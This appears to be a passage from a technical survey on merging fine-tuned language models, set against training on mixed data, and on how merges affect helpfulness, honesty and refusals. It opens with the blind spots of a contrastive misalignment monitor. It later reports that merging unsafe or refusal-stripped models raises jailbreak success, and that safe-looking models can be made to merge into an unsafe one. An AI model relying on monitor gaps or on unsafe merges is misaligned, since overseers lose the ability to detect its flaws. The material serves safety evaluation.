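Contrastive monitoring also requires people to produce examples of the trait they want to detect. Fierro and Roger acknowledge that the resulting direction may miss kinds of misalignment that are too subtle for people to recognize. It would also miss misalignment that arises from a model's reasoning during use, if training had not moved the weights toward a misaligned persona.

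## Is it better to merge specialised models or to train one on mixed data?

A developer who wants a model to be helpful, honest and harmless can train it once on a mixture of examples for all three goals, or train a separate copy for each goal and merge the copies. If the developer needs only one balance between the goals, merging doesn't save compute as it does in rewarded soups, because three runs, each on a third of the data, together take about as many steps as one run on all of it. The choice then depends mainly on which method gives the better model.

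In principle, training one model on mixed data has an advantage. If learning to be honest makes the model less helpful, later steps in the same run can repair the damage, because the run keeps returning to both kinds of example. Copies trained separately never get this correction. However, merging lets the developer change how much each goal counts, or drop a goal, after training.

### How task vectors interfere

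A merge suffers from interference when one copy's weight changes cancel or weaken another's. Suppose training for three goals changes three weights as follows:

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Honesty | 0.5 | −0.1 | 0.6 |
| Harmlessness | −0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Plain average | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.47 |
| TIES | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.43 |

Weight 1 moved in opposite directions in different copies, so averaging them hardly changes it. Weight 2 matters mostly for helpfulness, and averaging shrinks its change from 0.9 to 0.3. Adding the three task vectors in full would restore the full 0.9, but it would also move weight 3 by 1.4, twice as far as it moved in any of the copies.

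Opposite signs are probably very common. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (Hitit, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) compared task vectors from public fine-tuned versions of the same model and found that most pairs had a cosine similarity near zero. Two unrelated vectors have opposite signs on about half of the weights.

TIES, a merging method from 2023, tries to remove these conflicts in three steps:

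1. Trim each task vector by keeping only its largest changes and setting the rest to zero. Keeping two out of three turns the harmlessness vector into (−0.8, 0, 0.7).
2. Choose a sign for each weight, according to whether the positive or the negative changes have the larger total. For weight 1, the positive changes total 1.1 and the negative ones 0.8, so the sign is positive.
3. Discard the changes with the other sign, add up the rest and divide by the number of models. (Some versions divide by the number of changes that remain for that weight.)

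Weight 1 now moves by 0.37 instead of 0.10, which should preserve more of what the helpful and honest copies learned. But TIES does this by discarding the harmlessness change, the largest of the three. If the model's refusals depend on weight 1, the merged model could be less safe than one made by plain averaging.

DARE instead deletes entries at random. Each entry δ of a task vector becomes zero with probability p, and otherwise becomes δ/(1 − p). With p = 0.9, a tenth of the entries remain and are multiplied by ten, so the expected change is still 0.1 × 10δ = δ. Direct clashes are rare, because the entries for a given weight remain in both of two task vectors only 1% of the time. But to first order, the merge has the same effect on average, because opposing changes keep their expected sizes. The random deletions also add noise. DARE-TIES combines the two methods by deleting entries at random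 and then choosing signs.

Both methods check for conflict one weight at a time, but changes to different weights can also interact, as they did in the toy network. Comparing signs would not reveal such interactions.

### A direct comparison on three goals

In *Mix Data or Merge Models?*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) compared the two approaches on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. They sorted ten preference datasets into five groups: helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness, helpfulness with honesty, and helpfulness with harmlessness. For merging, they trained one copy of the model on each group with DPO and combined the five copies in thirteen ways. For mixing, they trained a single model on data from all the groups, choosing the mixture in three ways. The simplest adjusted the proportions by rule of thumb, another selected examples with a reward model that scores several qualities,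 and the third, Hummer, used an AI model's judgments to limit conflict between the datasets.

The helpfulness score averages eight tests of knowledge, mathematics, programming and conversation. Honesty is the percentage of answers without invented facts. Harmlessness averages the percentage of safe replies and the percentage of harmless but alarming questions that the model answers. These are the results for Llama 3, where the last column averages the relative gains on the three goals:

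| Method | Helpfulness | Honesty | Safe replies (%) | Harmless questions answered (%) | Average gain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 58.8 | 53.5 | 91.2 | 27.0 | – |
| Mixture, rule of thumb | 59.7 | 54.7 | 92.1 | 35.4 | 3.9 |
| Mixture, Hummer | **60.1** | 55.6 | **92.1** | 50.1 | 8.8 |
| Merge, task arithmetic | 58.8 | 57.3 | 91.4 | 28.3 | 2.8 |
| Merge, TIES | 58.8 | 54.3 | 89.1 | 29.1 | 0.5 |
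| Merge, DARE | 59.6 | 57.0 | 91.9 | 38.8 | 6.2 |
| Merge, plain average | 59.6 | 57.8 | 91.7 | 41.5 | 7.4 |
| Merge, rewarded soup | 59.9 | 57.6 | 90.9 | 50.1 | 9.6 |
| Merge, TSV-Merge | 59.3 | 56.2 | 89.4 | 67.8 | 13.0 |
| Merge, RESM | 59.6 | **58.2** | 89.9 | **69.3** | **15.0** |

TSV-Merge breaks each layer's weight change into directions, keeps the strongest ones, and makes the directions from different copies orthogonal before adding them. Yang and colleagues' own refinement, RESM, adjusts two things for each layer: each copy's share, based on the copy's unusually large weight changes, and the number of directions kept.

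Yang and colleagues conclude that merging is better than mixing, but the result depends heavily on the merging method. They report a gain of 10.2% for Hummer, the best mixture, and only four of the thirteen merges beat that. However, Hummer's individual scores give a gain of 8.8%, which seven merges beat. Using the lower figure, a developer who picked one of the merging methods at random would have had roughly an even chance of doing better than Hummer.

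About three quarters of RESM's average gain comes from harmlessness, and all of that comes from answering more harmless questions. The original Llama 3 answered only 27% of them, so there was a lot of room for improvement. RESM's share of safe replies fell slightly, while Hummer's rose. Hummer also scored higher on helpfulness. A developer worried mainly about dangerous answers might prefer the mixture, while one worried about needless refusals would prefer the merge. The honesty test had only 500 prompts, so differences of two or three points may be due to chance.

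One of the five specialised models did surprisingly well without any merging. It was trained only on the datasets for helpfulness with harmlessness, and its average gain of 9.7% was higher than the gains of eight of the thirteen merges and the recalculated figure for Hummer. Good data for the main conflict, between helpfulness and harmlessness, may matter as much as the choice between mixing data and merging models.

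Mistral gained much less from either approach. Hummer's gain was 1.5%, and again only four merges beat it, two of them by 0.05 points or less. RESM gained 3.4% and TSV-Merge 2.5%, while the plain average had no effect and the rewarded soup did slightly worse than the original model. Every merge also scored lower on honesty than every mixture, the reverse of the plain average's and RESM's results on Llama 3. The goals also conflicted more clearly in Mistral. Training it for honesty alone lowered its harmlessness score from 76.4 to 72.4, and training it for harmlessness alone lowered honesty from 62.2 to 59.0.

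A third option is to train on the goals one after another. Yang and colleagues trained Llama 3 in three stages, first on helpfulness with honesty, then on helpfulness with harmlessness, and then on helpfulness alone. The final model gained 12.2% on average, more than any model trained on a mixture, although it used only three of the five groups of data. RESM reached 14.6% in this setting. For Mistral, the final stage gained 0.4% and RESM gained 2.8%.

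### Do complex merging methods beat a plain average?

The success of TSV-Merge and RESM suggests that a sophisticated method is worth the trouble, but Hitit and colleagues found otherwise. They took four models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, and downloaded twelve public fine-tuned versions of each. They merged random selections of these versions and measured accuracy on sixteen tests, mostly of knowledge and reasoning. The table shows the average change from the original model, in percentage points:

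| Method | 2 models merged | 6 models merged | 12 models merged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |

Model Stock moves the average of the fine-tuned models back toward the original model, and moves it further when their task vectors differ more in direction. Like TSV-Merge, Subspace Boosting and Iso-C work on the main directions of each layer's weight change. Subspace Boosting strengthens the weaker directions, and Iso-C makes all the main directions equally strong.

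Only task arithmetic reliably improved on the original model, and the gain was small, at about one point. With twelve models merged, it also beat the best single fine-tuned version in three of the four families. None of the more complex methods beat it, except Subspace Boosting, which had a negligible lead with twelve models.

The winning method was actually an average, however, because the software that Hitit and colleagues used divides the summed task vectors by the number of models unless the user turns this off. When they turned it off, accuracy dropped quickly as they increased the scale of the merge. Averaging is safer because unrelated changes partly cancel, as in WARP's plain averages, so the merged model stays close to the original. TIES prevents much of this cancellation by discarding small changes and changes with opposing signs, which leaves a longer vector. In their tests, TIES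 worked best at a tenth of full strength, where it changed the model very little.

The two studies' results differ most for TSV-Merge, which came second in one and next to last in the other. The choice of models to merge probably explains much of the difference. Yang and colleagues trained all five copies with the same algorithm for clearly defined goals, while Hitit and colleagues merged whatever developers had published, including a financial model, an Italian one and several with their refusals deliberately removed. In a separate test with only mathematical and medical specialists, Hitit and colleagues found that merging models from both fields worked almost as well as merging models from one field. Complex merging methods seem to need models with distinct roles.

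The studies also measured different things. A merge that included models without refusals could keep its accuracy but become more dangerous, and the sixteen tests would not detect the added danger.

### What one unsafe ingredient does

Hammoud and colleagues examined this risk in a 2024 paper subtitled "One Bad Model Spoils the Bunch". To address it, they included safety examples in the data used to choose the merging coefficients, so that the choice accounts for safety as well as the specialists' skills.

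In *LED-Merging*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2025) merged Llama 3 8B Instruct with a programming model derived from the same pre-trained Llama 3. Attacks from HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests, succeeded 21.5% of the time against the Instruct model and 61.3% of the time against the programming model. The merged model was more vulnerable than Instruct when made with task arithmetic (38.0%) or TIES (45.0%), but less vulnerable when made with Model Stock (17.3%). Including an unsafe model therefore doesn't always make the merged model much less safe. The medical and financial merges described earlier also stayed nearly as safe as Llama 3 Instruct, although the specialists in them were not safe.

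These merges also show why safety should count when choosing a merging method. A developer who compared them on programming alone would have chosen a method called Breadcrumbs, which solved 53.4% of the test problems but let 39.5% of attacks succeed. Choosing Model Stock instead would have lowered the programming score by about six points, to 47.0%, and cut successful attacks by more than half.

Ma and colleagues propose their own method, LED-Merging, which tries to keep safety and skills in separate weights:

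1. Using example questions and answers for each task, score every weight by the average size of θ · ∂L/∂θ. This estimates how much the loss would change if the weight were set to zero. Do this for both the pre-trained model and the fine-tuned one.
2. For each task vector, keep only the weights that score highly in both models.
3. Remove any weight that more than one task vector has kept, then add the remaining changes to the pre-trained model.

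In the earlier example, TIES settled the conflict over weight 1 in favor of helpfulness and honesty. If all three copies depended on that weight, LED-Merging would leave it unchanged.

The table shows what happened when Ma and colleagues merged Llama 3 Instruct with the programming model and a mathematics model:

| Model | Successful attacks, HarmBench (%) | Successful attacks, SORRY-Bench (%) | School mathematics (%) | Programming (%) |
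|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 Instruct | 21.5 | 18.7 | 81.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics model | 42.0 | 50.6 | 79.0 | – |
| Programming model | 61.3 | 90.4 | – | 33.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 32.0 | 38.4 | 13.1 | 21.8 |
| TIES | 41.3 | 46.4 | 53.0 | 50.2 |
| Model Stock | 23.3 | 17.8 | 52.9 | 47.8 |
| LED-Merging | 20.8 | 10.4 | 52.4 | 44.6 |

LED-Merging was the safest of these merges, but Model Stock came close on HarmBench and was slightly better at mathematics and programming. Every merge lost at least 26 points in school mathematics, even though two of the original models scored about 80%. Ma and colleagues say in their abstract that LED-Merging preserves 95% of useful performance, but its mathematics score of 52.4% is only about two thirds of the mathematics model's. The programming scores are also doubtful, because Llama 3 Instruct solved 1.0% of the problems here but 59.0% in Yang and colleagues'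 tests on an extended version of the same benchmark. The low score is probably due to the format of its answers.

A test on Mistral 7B compared merging with and without the step that removes shared weights. Without it, the merged model scored 72.9% in school mathematics, but 63.0% of HarmBench attacks succeeded. With it, only 16.0% of attacks succeeded, but the mathematics score fell to 50.3%, about the same as Mistral Instruct's 50.2% before merging. The step made the model safer but removed nearly all the improvement in school mathematics, so it didn't really resolve the conflict between the two. This is a version of a dilemma Song and Zheng describe, in which cautious merges may do too little for safety and aggressive edits damage other abilities.

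The merged Mistral was also much safer than either of the models it was made from, where attacks succeeded 54.8% and 46.0% of the time. Ma and colleagues excluded from the safety comparison some failed merges that looked safe only because they no longer answered anything. They did not test whether the remaining models refused harmless questions, so part of the improvement could still come from excessive refusals.

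Two ingredients trained for safety can interfere as well. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Rocha and colleagues (2026) merged two versions of the 1-billion-weight Gemma 3 model. One had learned to classify how harmful a request is, and the other to refuse requests written to get around its safeguards. They summarise the result in their subtitle as "refusal overwrites recognition". Testing the ingredients separately does not ensure that the merged model is safe, because *When Safe Models Merge into Danger* (2026) found that models that look safe on their own can be made to merge into an unsafe one.

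### Merging specialists in a commercial model

Cohere used merging on a larger scale to build a model for businesses. *Command A* (2025) credits a merging-based approach for the model's expert-level performance across diverse capabilities. Cohere also credits improvements to the data and architecture, and what it calls self-refinement algorithms, so the model's results aren't enough to determine how much merging contributed. Hitit and colleagues cite Command A as evidence that merged models can keep much of each specialist's performance in its own field but don't outperform them.

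A company may accept a merged model that keeps most of each specialist's ability, because merging makes the work easier to divide. Separate teams can each train a specialist, and a team that improves its data can retrain one specialist instead of the whole model. Only merging is possible when the specialists already exist and their training data isn't available. A developer who has all the data and needs one fixed balance between objectives has less reason to merge. A carefully chosen data mixture did about as well as a typical merge in Yang and colleagues' experiments, and it doesn't require finding a merging method that suits the specialists.

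## When does interpolation between aligned models break down?

A merged model can lose abilities that both of its source models have. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, merged the mathematics and programming versions of Qwen2.5-7B. The two source models solved 84.4% and 81.8% of a set of school mathematics problems, but the merged model solved only 22.0%. Of the 22 merges they tried across four model families, seven performed far worse than the base model.

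This is worse than a merge that works but misses the Pareto front. It usually means a loss barrier separates the ingredients. A behavior can also switch within a narrow range of λ without any barrier, as explicit reasoning did in the merges of instruct and reasoning models. A similar switch in refusals could be dangerous, because a small change in λ would produce a very different model.

### A steep rise that may not be a barrier

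In *Weight-Space Geometry of Offline Reasoning Training*, Nikolich, Kiselev and colleagues (2026) looked for barriers between models trained with different methods. They used LoRA to train copies of Qwen3-4B on mathematics solutions written by a stronger model. SFT imitated all the solutions, RIFT weighted each one by whether it was correct, and offline GRPO compared each one with others for the same problem. DPO learned from pairs of better and worse solutions.

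They concluded that SFT, RIFT and offline GRPO shared a basin, a connected region of low loss, but that a sharp barrier separated RIFT from DPO. Their evidence is that the loss on the path to DPO went from 3.82 to 7.06 to 8.64. These values rise steadily, and 8.64 is the loss of the DPO model itself. The RIFT model's loss was 2.25. If the three values belong to merges with 50%, 75% and 100% DPO, the comparison with a straight line is:

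| DPO's share | Measured loss | Straight line between the ends | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 3.82 | 5.45 | −1.63 |
| 0.75 | 7.06 | 7.04 | +0.02 |
| 1 | 8.64 | 8.64 | 0 |

On this reading, there is practically no barrier. The loss also rose steadily between SFT and offline GRPO, from 2.06 to 4.93, and Nikolich and colleagues counted those two models as sharing a basin.

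The loss is also a poor measure of mathematical ability here. It depends on the probability the model assigns to the correct answer immediately after the question, before any working. The DPO model rarely begins with the answer because it writes long solutions. On problems they solved correctly in a hard competition, its median solution was 5,100 characters, compared with 1,100 for SFT. It had the highest loss of these models but also the highest accuracy on school mathematics, 93.5% compared with 87% to 88% for the others. Nikolich and colleagues acknowledge that length affects the loss, but still conclude that interpolation destroys the solution. Testing that would require having the merged models write full solutions and counting the correct ones.

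### Do different training methods cause barriers?

Hoy, Wang and Pan (2026), in *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry*, found no barrier between models trained with two methods that differ even more. They trained two copies of Qwen3-4B on the same four tasks in sequence, including arithmetic puzzles and chemistry. One was trained with GRPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm that compares several responses to each prompt. The other was trained with evolution strategies, which add random noise to the weights of many copies of the model, score those copies, and move the weights toward the noise that scored well. Evolution strategies moved the weights 94 times as far as GRPO, in an almost orthogonal direction. Yet on every task, the accuracy of the merged models stayed close to or above the straight line between the accuracies of the two trained models.

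Their explanation is that evolution strategies mostly wander at random through directions that hardly affect the tasks. For a pure random walk, the expected squared distance is

a²Td/N,

where a is the step size, T the number of steps, d the number of weights and N the number of noisy copies. With a = 0.00075, T = 100, d = 4 billion and N = 30, the predicted distance is 86.6. The measured distance after the first task was 87.3. Interpolation shrinks this random movement, which has little effect on the tasks either way. The movement wasn't entirely harmless, though, as a score for general knowledge fell from 77.5% to 73.8% over the four tasks.

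This shows that a large distance or a different algorithm does not always produce a barrier. But Hoy and colleagues tested only three merges between the two endpoints, measured accuracy instead of loss, and trained both copies for the same goals.

Motyka, Walkowiak and colleagues (2025), in *Is heterogeneous model soup tasty?*, tested alignment more directly. They trained copies of a 12-billion-weight Polish model with DPO, ORPO and KTO, which learns from single responses labeled good or bad. Llama 3.1 70B then judged whether each model's responses to 181 prompts were at least as good as reference answers. The table shows how far even merges scored above or below the average of their two ingredients, in percentage points:

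| Merged pair | Safety | Factual accuracy | Conciseness | Proactivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORPO and DPO | −1.5 | −2.9 | −11.4 | −19.8 |
| ORPO and KTO | −0.6 | −1.3 | −1.7 | +6.8 |
| DPO and KTO | −0.4 | −2.9 | −6.3 | −22.2 |
| Two DPO models | 0.0 | −1.6 | +1.5 | −8.0 |

Safety and factual accuracy hardly changed, and Motyka and colleagues describe the merges as often close to a linear compromise. Proactivity was a clear exception, with two of the three mixed pairs scoring about 20 points below the average of their ingredient models. The connectivity condition therefore failed for proactivity but held approximately for safety.

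SLERP failed completely when researchers applied it to all the weights. The merged models worked only after they took an ordinary average of the weights in the normalization layers, which rescale activations. They suggest that these layers are unusually sensitive. The SLERP formula may also have caused the failure, because it divides by the sine of the angle between two task vectors. Alignment training left most of the normalization weights unchanged, so many of the task vectors there would be zero, and the angle between two zero vectors is undefined.

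The optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight changes, can also matter. *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026) proves that in narrow networks, different optimizers can reach solutions separated by a barrier. The proof doesn't establish how often this affects fine-tuned language models, which are far wider.

### Different starting models and different strategies

There is much stronger evidence that interpolation breaks down when the models come from different starting models, though matching their internal order can prevent much of the drop in performance. *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) tested networks that divide the work among several subnetworks, called experts. In small image classifiers with four experts, merging lowered accuracy by 14.2 points without matching and by 1.5 points with it.

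However, a shared pre-trained model doesn't always prevent barriers. In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned many copies of BERT, a small language model from 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies differed only in the order of the training data and the random starting weights of the final layer. They did about equally well on ordinary test questions, but large barriers separated some pairs.

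The barriers lay between models that used different strategies to judge whether one sentence implies another. "The dog scared the cat" implies "The cat was scared by the dog" but not "The dog was scared by the cat". A model that only checks for shared words would accept both. Models that relied on shared words merged well with one another, as did models that used sentence structure, but merging across the two groups raised the loss. More training seldom helped. In a related task, models near the boundary between groups sometimes moved to the better group, while those well inside a group became more firmly settled there.

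Safety training could produce a similar split, with one copy refusing requests that contain alarming words and another refusing requests with a harmful purpose. Both could pass the same safety test and still merge badly. This is only an analogy, since BERT is tiny by current standards and its copies started from slightly different weights because their final layers were initialized separately.

### Long training and high learning rates

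Ordinary post-training usually leaves models close enough to interpolate. Wang (2026), in *Block-Level Weight-Space Structure Persists Under Post-Training*, moved the layers of instruct models back toward their pre-trained versions and measured the loss on Wikipedia text. For Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and two Qwen2.5 models, the loss fell steadily along the path. For mathematics and programming versions of Qwen2.5-1.5B, which had much longer further training, the loss rose by 7.8 and 6.7 nats. One extra nat makes the correct token about 2.7 times less probable.

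These large rises need the same check as the RIFT and DPO figures, because Wang measured them from the specialized model rather than from a straight line between the losses at the two ends. In Llama 3.2 1B, the loss climbed from 3.22 to 5.91 and was highest at the pre-trained end, so there was no barrier by the usual definition. A loss of 5.91 is also implausibly high for a released model. The test interpolated the main layers, so the pre-trained end may have combined the pre-trained model's main layers with the instruct model's vocabulary layers. The results are better evidence that long training makes parts of two models incompatible than of how large the barrier between them is.

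Lee, Eo and colleagues ran a more controlled test. They continued pre-training two copies of one model, one on Japanese web pages and the other on biomedical abstracts. Training at a higher learning rate made each copy better in its own field but caused their merge to collapse. They had predicted this from the weights with the score

c√(I/K),

where K is the number of specialists, I is the variance of their weight changes, and c is the strength at which the merge applies the average change. If two specialists change a weight by 0.3 and −0.1, for example, the variance for that weight is 0.04. The score rises when the specialists move further apart. At a fixed learning rate, it grew roughly with the square root of the number of training tokens.

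A threshold on this score caught five of the seven failed merges and raised no false alarms among the 15 harmless ones. Predictions made in advance for 14 new merges were right in 12 cases. The number of weights that moved in opposite directions, which is the conflict TIES tries to fix, did not predict collapse. The paper's own repair method discards most of the averaged change when the score is high. It raised the failed merge's accuracy on school mathematics from 22.0% to 81.4%, but the repaired model solved only 30.2% of harder mathematics problems, compared with 53.6% for the mathematics specialist. The repair kept the models close to the base model's performance, so it prevents collapse but preserves little of what the specialists learned.

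Long training has a milder effect with LoRA. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, trained Qwen 3.5 specialists in five areas, including safety, for up to five times the number of steps that gave the lowest validation loss. The average barrier between specialists grew steadily but stayed below 0.35. Even so, a plain average of all five lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy, so a modest barrier between pairs didn't guarantee that averaging would work. In the largest model, the plain average's refusal rate on harmful requests fell from 25.5% at the best validation loss to 6.0% with longer training. With TIES, the refusal rate rose from 53.5% to 64.0%.

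### Goals with incompatible responses

Some failures depend more on the tasks than on the merging method. In *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026) merged eight copies of Qwen2.5-7B, each trained on a different language test. After plain averaging, accuracy at judging the sentiment of movie reviews fell only from 96.0% to 94.5%, but accuracy on WNLI, a test about what pronouns refer to, fell from 78.9% to 19.7%. Four of the five merging methods reduced the WNLI score by more than 70% of its original value, and the fifth reduced it by 45%.

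WNLI has two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%. A score of 19.7% suggests that the merged model systematically gave the wrong label or an invalid one. The labels may have conflicted. In the standard data files, 1 means "follows" in WNLI but "does not follow" in RTE, another of the eight tests. The merged model kept most of its RTE accuracy.

Cao, Ran and colleagues found that collapse was closely related to differences between the copies' hidden states (the activations inside the network) and hardly at all to simple measures of conflict between weights. If two copies need hidden states a distance Δ apart for the same prompt, the merged model's state must be at least Δ/2 from one of them, whatever the merging method. Based on this evidence, Song and Zheng recommend comparing hidden states before merging and treating opposite signs in the weights as a secondary warning. Differences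 in weights can still be informative, since the score of Lee, Eo and colleagues predicted most of the failures they observed.

In alignment, the incompatible responses are often an answer and a refusal. Suppose that for a borderline request, answering earns 1 point for helpfulness and 0 for harmlessness, while refusing earns the reverse. With a weight μ on harmlessness, the best policy always answers if μ is below 0.5 and always refuses if μ is above 0.5. *The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) proves more generally that when several actions are equally good, an arbitrarily small change in the reward can make a different one the only best choice, so the optimal policy jumps.

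Xu also proves that rewarding some randomness in the policy, known as entropy regularization, removes the jump. The KL penalty in RLHF has a similar effect when the reference model considers both responses possible. If it gives them equal probability in the example, the best policy refuses with probability

σ((2μ − 1)/β).

With β = 0.1, moving μ from 0.45 to 0.55 raises the refusal rate from 27% to 73%. With β = 0.01, the same move raises it from below 0.01% to above 99.99%, which is effectively a jump.

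Xu's theorem concerns the best policy for each reward, not the models on a line between two sets of weights. Along such a line, each token's probability changes continuously, but the model's visible behavior can still jump if it always picks the most probable token. If the probability of "Sure" falls from 51% to 49%, for example, the model could start refusing every request of a kind it used to answer.

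Retraining a model for each balance of objectives may not give a smoother trade-off than interpolation. *The Viscosity of Logic* (2026) varied β in DPO training of 7-billion-parameter models. In Mistral 7B, small changes in β sometimes reversed the model's preferences on logic questions, different random seeds gave opposite results at the same β, and the outcome depended on the order in which the model had trained at different settings.

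### How an average hides failure

Suppose a test contains 100 dangerous prompts and 100 harmless ones. A crude helpfulness grader gives 1 point for any full answer, and a crude harmlessness grader gives 1 point for any refusal. Three merged models could then get identical average scores:

| Model | Dangerous prompts answered | Harmless prompts refused | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
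| Good judgment | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Random | 50 | 50 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reversed | 100 | 100 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The reversed model gets every prompt wrong, answering half of them unsafely and needlessly refusing the other half. If one specialist always answers and the other always refuses, all three models also satisfy the connectivity condition for an even merge. Real reward models are less crude, but the harmlessness model that rewarded refusing to discuss yogurt made the same kind of error. Reporting the two middle columns separately would expose the problem.

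### How to test a merge

A developer can catch most of these failures with a few tests, in this order:

1. **Check the ingredients.** Confirm that the models share a pre-trained ancestor, and measure how far apart they are. The variance that Lee, Eo and colleagues use takes about two minutes on an ordinary processor for a model with 7 billion weights.
2. **Sweep λ finely.** Start with steps of 0.05, and use smaller steps wherever a score changes quickly. Steps of 0.25 could miss a narrow failure, or a small gain. Kiss, Muntag and colleagues (2026), in *BUMP*, found that wide image classifiers, once aligned, gained an average of 0.18 points of accuracy near λ = 0.1 and 0.9.
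3. **Measure every objective separately.** Compare each score with the straight line between the two ends and with the scores of neighboring merges. If the loss is 1.0 at both ends, 0.5 at λ = 0.25 and 0.75, and 0.9 in the middle, there is no barrier between the ends, but the middle is still a bad choice.
4. **Check fluency on full responses.** Look for repetition, the wrong language and responses that stop early. A model that writes gibberish can pass a test that only counts unsafe answers.
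5. **Use prompts unlike the training data.** Include disguised harmful requests, harmless requests with alarming words, and other languages. Keep some prompts out of the choice of λ, because the best of 21 merges will look better than it is on the prompts used to choose it.
6. **Compare with an ensemble and with retraining.** Run the original models together at the same balance, and train at least one model directly on the mixed objective.

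The number of prompts matters as much as the number of merges. A measured rate of 50% has a margin of error of about 7 points with 181 prompts and about 2 points with 2,000. Measuring rare but serious failures takes even more prompts.

Comparing the merge with an ensemble also helps locate the cause of a failure. If the ensemble works and the merge doesn't, the weights are probably incompatible, and a closer starting point or a different merging method may help. If both fail, the specialists' responses probably conflict, and changing the merging method is unlikely to be enough. The two approaches can also work together. For image classifiers, Kiss and colleagues got higher accuracy by combining merged weights with averaged logits than by averaging logits alone, though unlike merging alone, this requires running more than one model.

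Retraining shows whether a better compromise was available. It should use several random seeds, because a single run could fall on either side of an abrupt change in behavior.
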